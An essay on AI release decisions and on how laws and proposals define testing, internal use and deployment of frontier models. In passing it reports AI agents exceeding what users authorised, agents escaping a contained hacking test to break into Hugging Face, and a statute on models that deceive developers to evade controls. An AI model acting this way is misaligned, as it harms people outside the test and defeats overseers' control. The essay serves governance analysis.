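Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT and won the public's attention. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

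Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 because it worried about how a release would affect its competitors, not because Claude had failed a test. A test of the model could not have measured that effect. Safety and commercial interest diverged sharply, since waiting meant giving up the chance to launch first. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how valuable that chance was, and Anthropic was a young company with no product and no customers to disappoint. The decision shows that its founders were willing to wait, but it is weaker evidence of how a public company with investors and a large business to protect would act.

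OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of results from its internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, but in the tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised, Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU.

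Shelving the model was largely in OpenAI's commercial interest as well as safer. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, especially from a company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Customers might have sued or left. OpenAI also planned to keep using the base model, the version before final training, so it did not have to write off most of what it had spent. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company did lose revenue from a planned launch, and its researchers' objections evidently influenced the decision. But we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would shelve a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people.

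The third decision is Anthropic's. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

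Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the pause from the six-week delay to pretraining, though some news reports merged them. The delay affects a model that does not exist yet, while the pause holds back new models that could otherwise have gone on sale, until the classifiers are good enough. Products already on the market are unaffected. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, and Tech Trenches remarks that everything the company needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule.

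Amodei called the delays costly, and in the short term they probably are, because they postpone sales to general customers. Over a longer period, Anthropic's safety and commercial interests are closer. Anthropic had lost 18 days of Fable 5 sales to the jailbreak dispute in June, and better classifiers make a repeat less likely.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day of the announcements, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. An index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the pause.

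Insiders made all three decisions, and the company's own tests or staff found the safety fault in the two cases that involved one. The closest an outside evaluator has come to prompting such a decision is Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic replaced with later versions anyway. This supports the case for well-placed internal testers. But companies have more reason to publicise the times they held back than the launches that went ahead over a tester's objection, so the public record probably makes internal testers look more successful than they are.

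### Competition and the dropped pledge to pause

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a less careful rival. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. He also listed that delay among the company's costly choices in a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that the choices Amodei listed had a substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

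Some companies' frameworks make allowance for this pressure. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause, under which Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

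The logic is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a rival launches with safeguards that stop 90%. The first company could relax to 95% and still have stronger safeguards than its rival, but five times as many attacks would get through. A third company could then use that 95% to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

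In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make a model acceptably safe, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

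The strength of this argument depends on how one company's pause affects the others. Suppose two developers each independently have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 5%. Stopping increases the danger only if the remaining developer's risk then rises above 9.75%, for instance because it no longer benefits from the other's safety research or feels pressure to match its standards. That is possible, but Anthropic would need evidence that its influence on rivals is that large.

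Amodei believes that a company's responsible practices can have a large effect through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which the practices help the company recruit and competitors then copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi accepts that the effect is real but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job.

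The November pause shows that a company can drop a pledge to stop and still hold models back without waiting for its rivals. But outsiders can no longer accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise if it decides differently next time. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but thezvi objects that he has not explained how the company would find that out.

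## What the law counts as testing and as release

Anthropic was free to drop its pledge to pause because nobody else could enforce it. A company can't drop a legal duty so easily, but legislators have to decide when the duty begins. They can tie it to the start of training, first use inside the company, first access by an outsider, or first sale. Anything the company does before that event counts as development or testing and carries lighter duties or none.

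*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. The researchers thought a court could read "deploy" in most of these texts to cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a company's lawyers would argue for the narrower reading, so the exact wording of each statute matters a lot.

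### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it charges nothing. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, which would normally cover lending a model to an evaluator.

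The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which means trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant to keep its July 2026 cybersecurity test in a closed environment, so the company probably would not have lost the exemption because the agents escaped.

The Act is less clear about internal use. Recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model only to summarise staff meetings is probably outside the rules. The exclusion is less likely to apply if the model writes much of the code for a product the company sells, but the recital doesn't define how much the product must depend on the model.

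Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, its risks, the tests and safeguards, and why the company considers release acceptable. They must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to study the report before customers get the model.

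Some European duties start earlier. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ computing operations, and it may learn this before training ends. The code also calls for signatories to assess risks during development. A company needs no licence to start selling a general-purpose model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

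### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines "deploy" as making such a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model.

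The law has separate rules for internal use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. It must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

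These summaries are the closest statutory equivalent to Anthropic's voluntary risk reports, but the public doesn't automatically see them. The duty is also fairly weak because it covers "any assessment" the company has made and requires no specific tests.

The incident-reporting rules also distinguish tests from ordinary operation. A developer must report when a model deceives it to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify because it happened during an OpenAI test designed to measure hacking skill, not deception. A separate category covers loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or injury.

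The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training and evaluation, and banned deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

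OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, treats Illinois' SB 315 and the other two state laws as having common requirements. Their definitions may still differ, so the Illinois row in the table is correct only if the state defines deployment as California does.

| Law | Event that triggers the main report | Access for testing | Internal use | Power to stop a release |
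|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | First commercial supply in the Union | Exempt before that point, except for real-world testing | Mostly exempt if purely internal | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | First access for a third party to use the model | Exempt if evaluation or development is the main purpose | Published framework and periodic summaries to the state | None, only fines of up to $1 million per violation |
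| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Close to California's rules, with reports to a new state office | None, only fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, if the definitions match | As in California, if the definitions match | Similar requirements | None comparable to the Commission's |

### One model under four laws

Suppose a large developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its staff use the model for three months. The company then lends it to an outside evaluator and gives access to 50 paying partners, some of them in Europe. It never sells the model to anyone else.

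During the first three months, none of the four laws requires the company to publish a report on the model. In California it must apply its published framework and include any assessment of risks from the model's internal use in its next summary to the state. New York would require much the same from 2027, as would Illinois if its rules match. In Europe the company must already have notified the Commission that the model passed the computing threshold, but it must provide a Model Report only if the internal use is essential to a product or service for others.

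Under California law, a company does not deploy a model by lending it to a third party mainly for evaluation. In Europe, the loan counts as testing before the model reaches the market.

Giving the model to the 50 partners ends the testing stage, because none of the definitions requires a minimum number of customers or an offer to the public. The company must publish a transparency report in California and give the AI Office a Model Report, even though it never plans a general release. If all the partners were outside Europe and kept the model out of products sold there, the company would probably never have to give the AI Office the Model Report.

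The company could not make the 50 partners' access count as testing just by calling them testers. If they pay for the model and use it in their normal work, evaluation is hardly the main purpose. Partners who pay nothing, use the model every day and report faults each week are harder to classify, because their access serves both evaluation and ordinary work. The company would be the first to judge which purpose is primary, and the state might never learn of a doubtful case.

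A limited release like Project Glasswing would probably count as deployment in California, so a company can't avoid these laws by keeping a model in "preview". But it can avoid most public reporting by keeping the model entirely to itself, as Anthropic could have done with Model 2 if it had not promised to publish risk reports.

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites but does not require developers to give the US government early access to "covered frontier models". The order mainly concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for classified benchmarking. If those classified tests determine which models are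 covered, outsiders may be unable to check whether a developer should have taken part.

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but summaries of the order differ on what kind of release ends the period. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), the period ends when the model goes out "more broadly". A more specific summary by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), puts the 30 days before the developer gives other trusted partners early access. On that reading, the government would see the model in the invented case before the 50 partners did.

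A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty calendar days are about 21 business days, just over the European code's guideline of 20. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer much less.

Taking part in testing under the order is voluntary. The order states that it gives no authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models (Alston & Bird, 2026). The government can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it can't block the model's release under the order. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding.

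The order can build on voluntary agreements that major developers already had with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models for national security risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It could make such testing routine for the companies that agree to it. A company that refuses would face no penalty under the order and might reach the market up to a month sooner.

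Ten days after the order, the government used export controls, a separate area of law, to stop Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had no formal procedure for refusing a release, but it could in effect recall a model without first publishing a standard that the model had failed. This is arguably worse for developers than a formal test, because they can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen.

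### Proposals for mandatory tests

OpenAI's federal proposal has the same date as the order. It would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, so that companies can keep releasing small updates.

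Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that presents unacceptable risks. A government agency or licensed private organisations would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), whether the rules apply depends on a model's capabilities, and revenue and spending thresholds identify very large developers.

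By November, Amodei wanted the duties to begin earlier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five elements he proposed for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. The government could block commercial releases, internal deployments and training.
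- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for instance through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

WPXI quotes Amodei as saying that the last element could mean blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The waiting period could last 60 to 90 days.

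| Proposal or order | When outside testing or assessment comes in | Can the government block the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Before release, if the developer agrees | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Before public release, plus periodic assessments | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | In connection with release | Yes, and it can reverse a release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | For training, internal deployment and release | Yes, including training and internal deployment |

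The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the June and November proposals. A test before public release would not have covered the prototype behind most of the break-in. OpenAI's June proposal called for incident reports only on "deployed models" and on unauthorised access to weights. But it also recommended periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal deployments, because tests tied to a launch might not give governments enough information. Those assessments might have found weak monitoring at OpenAI if they had been done in time.

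An earlier trigger creates new problems of definition. If each training run on a "new" model requires a risk assessment, a company can avoid one by describing its next run as an update to an old model. A requirement to test a model before internal use must exempt the tests themselves, or nobody could run them. But an unconditional exemption would have covered the test that led to the break-in, so it needs conditions, such as an isolated environment and live monitoring.

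Amodei's proposal has critics on both sides. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers and register cars. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would also need a legal test for recognising that kind of AI, preferably one that can be applied before the AI is fully built.

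### A gate that opens when the tester is late

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have a fixed time to finish each evaluation. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could deploy the model "without penalty". This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but it also means that models could reach the public before their evaluations are finished when the agency is overloaded.

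In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) argues that this weakens an evaluation that already could not stop a release. She compares CAISI to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. She considers disclosure and later liability workable for most of the proposal but not for the worst harms, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe does not undo it.

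An agency could quickly fall behind. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and one team needs 30 days for each evaluation. The team can examine 12 of the 20 models, and the other eight go on sale untested. A second team would raise capacity to 24, but the two teams could cover all 20 models only if the launches were evenly spaced. If three companies each submitted a model in the same week and the deadline were also 30 days, two models would get a full evaluation and the third would get none.

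Companies could take advantage of this by launching when their competitors do or by answering the agency's questions slowly. OpenAI lists the agency's own constraints as examples of valid reasons for a missed deadline, but it doesn't explain what would happen if the developer caused the delay. A statute could exclude from the deadline any time the agency spends waiting for the company.

Khan suggests either funding the agency well enough to keep up or giving it a time-limited extension instead of allowing the model's release. She notes that a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and she expects a shortage of experts to limit the agency more than a shortage of computing power. An extension would help with a temporary backlog, but legislators would still have to decide what happens when it runs out. They could then let a limited group use the model while testing continues,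 so that neither the company nor the public bears the whole burden of the delay.

More tests alone would not make the gate effective. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk", which several of its duties depend on. She cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which after four years still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

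### Separate permissions for aircraft and drugs

Amodei's comparison with aviation is more useful than the picture of an inspector approving a finished aircraft, because American law authorizes test flights and commercial use separately. A manufacturer can fly a prototype under an experimental certificate before showing that its design meets normal safety standards. But the aircraft can't carry paying passengers, and test flights must take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with little air traffic. These conditions protect people on the ground, who never agreed to take part in the test.

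To sell the aircraft for ordinary use, the manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design, approval for its production process, and a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the agency's supervision of that work. Putting a government agency in charge therefore does not by itself make the testers independent.

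Drug regulation shows how the effect of a regulator's failure to respond can change with the number of people at risk. Before testing a new drug on people, an American company sends its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can normally begin the first trial after 30 days unless the agency objects. That trial is limited to a small group of volunteers whom doctors monitor, and the FDA can halt it later. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's explicit approval, and it has to wait for that approval even if the agency misses its target date.

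OpenAI's proposal applies the more permissive default to general release. An AI law modelled on medical regulation would instead let a developer begin a contained test or open the model to a small group if the agency did not respond within a set period, while a general release would have to wait for the agency's decision. A slow agency could not then stop research, but it could delay products for a long time.

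Speed is a serious weakness of both analogies. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he wants the process to be faster. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Certifying each new model as thoroughly as a drug would leave the public with models several generations behind those inside the companies. Models also change faster than aircraft designs, and an agency would have to decide which of their frequent updates need new approval.

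Neither permission covers a company's internal use of its own model. An unreleased model, unlike an unapproved aircraft, can do much of the research for its successor, and that work is neither a test nor a sale. A law with only those two categories would either exempt internal use or treat an employee asking for help with code like a public launch. Amodei's proposed waiting period amounts to a third permission, for using a model in AI research.

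Stix and colleagues looked at several other industries and paid most attention to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they considered closest to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it can possess the most dangerous pathogens. Possession would be a suitable trigger for rules on protecting model weights, since thieves can take an unreleased model as easily as a commercial one. But the government can list dangerous pathogens by name, while a developer may not know how dangerous a model is until it has trained and tested it. The law would need an earlier sign of danger, such as computing power or a forecast of the model's abilities.

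### Harm that begins before the sale

Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts raised the basic objection to this approach three years before the accidents of 2026. His *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which a company builds a product, tests it, and either sells it or sends it back for more work.

Like METR two years later, he argued that this suits ordinary products but not AI, which can cause serious harm while its developers are still training or testing it. Product-safety rules are meant to prevent harm by allowing only systems that have passed testing to have influence, but an advanced AI might take influence that nobody had given it. He also thought that nobody could yet reliably predict from tests how a finished AI would behave in use.

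The break-in at Hugging Face supports Korzekwa's point about harm during testing, though it was far from the catastrophe he had in mind. Tests can reveal dangers even if they can't prove a model safe, so his doubt about them is partly a matter of degree. He accepts that product-style rules may be useful alongside others. His objection is strongest against laws that apply only once a model is sold. Aviation and medicine avoid that mistake by regulating tests as well, which most AI laws don't do.

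Under ordinary liability law, a company may have to pay for damage it causes during development, even to people who are not its customers. Amodei wants that liability to remain even for companies that follow the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his proposal. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful before a launch. But a court acts after the damage, and a victim may struggle to identify which company's model was responsible.

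A federal law could also reduce the little oversight that exists. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and Amodei now wants states to be free to set stricter rules. Khan warns that Congress could override the states quickly, while the federal tests would take years to build. In the meantime, developers might no longer have to send California their summaries on internal use, and no federal inspector would be ready to examine the models.
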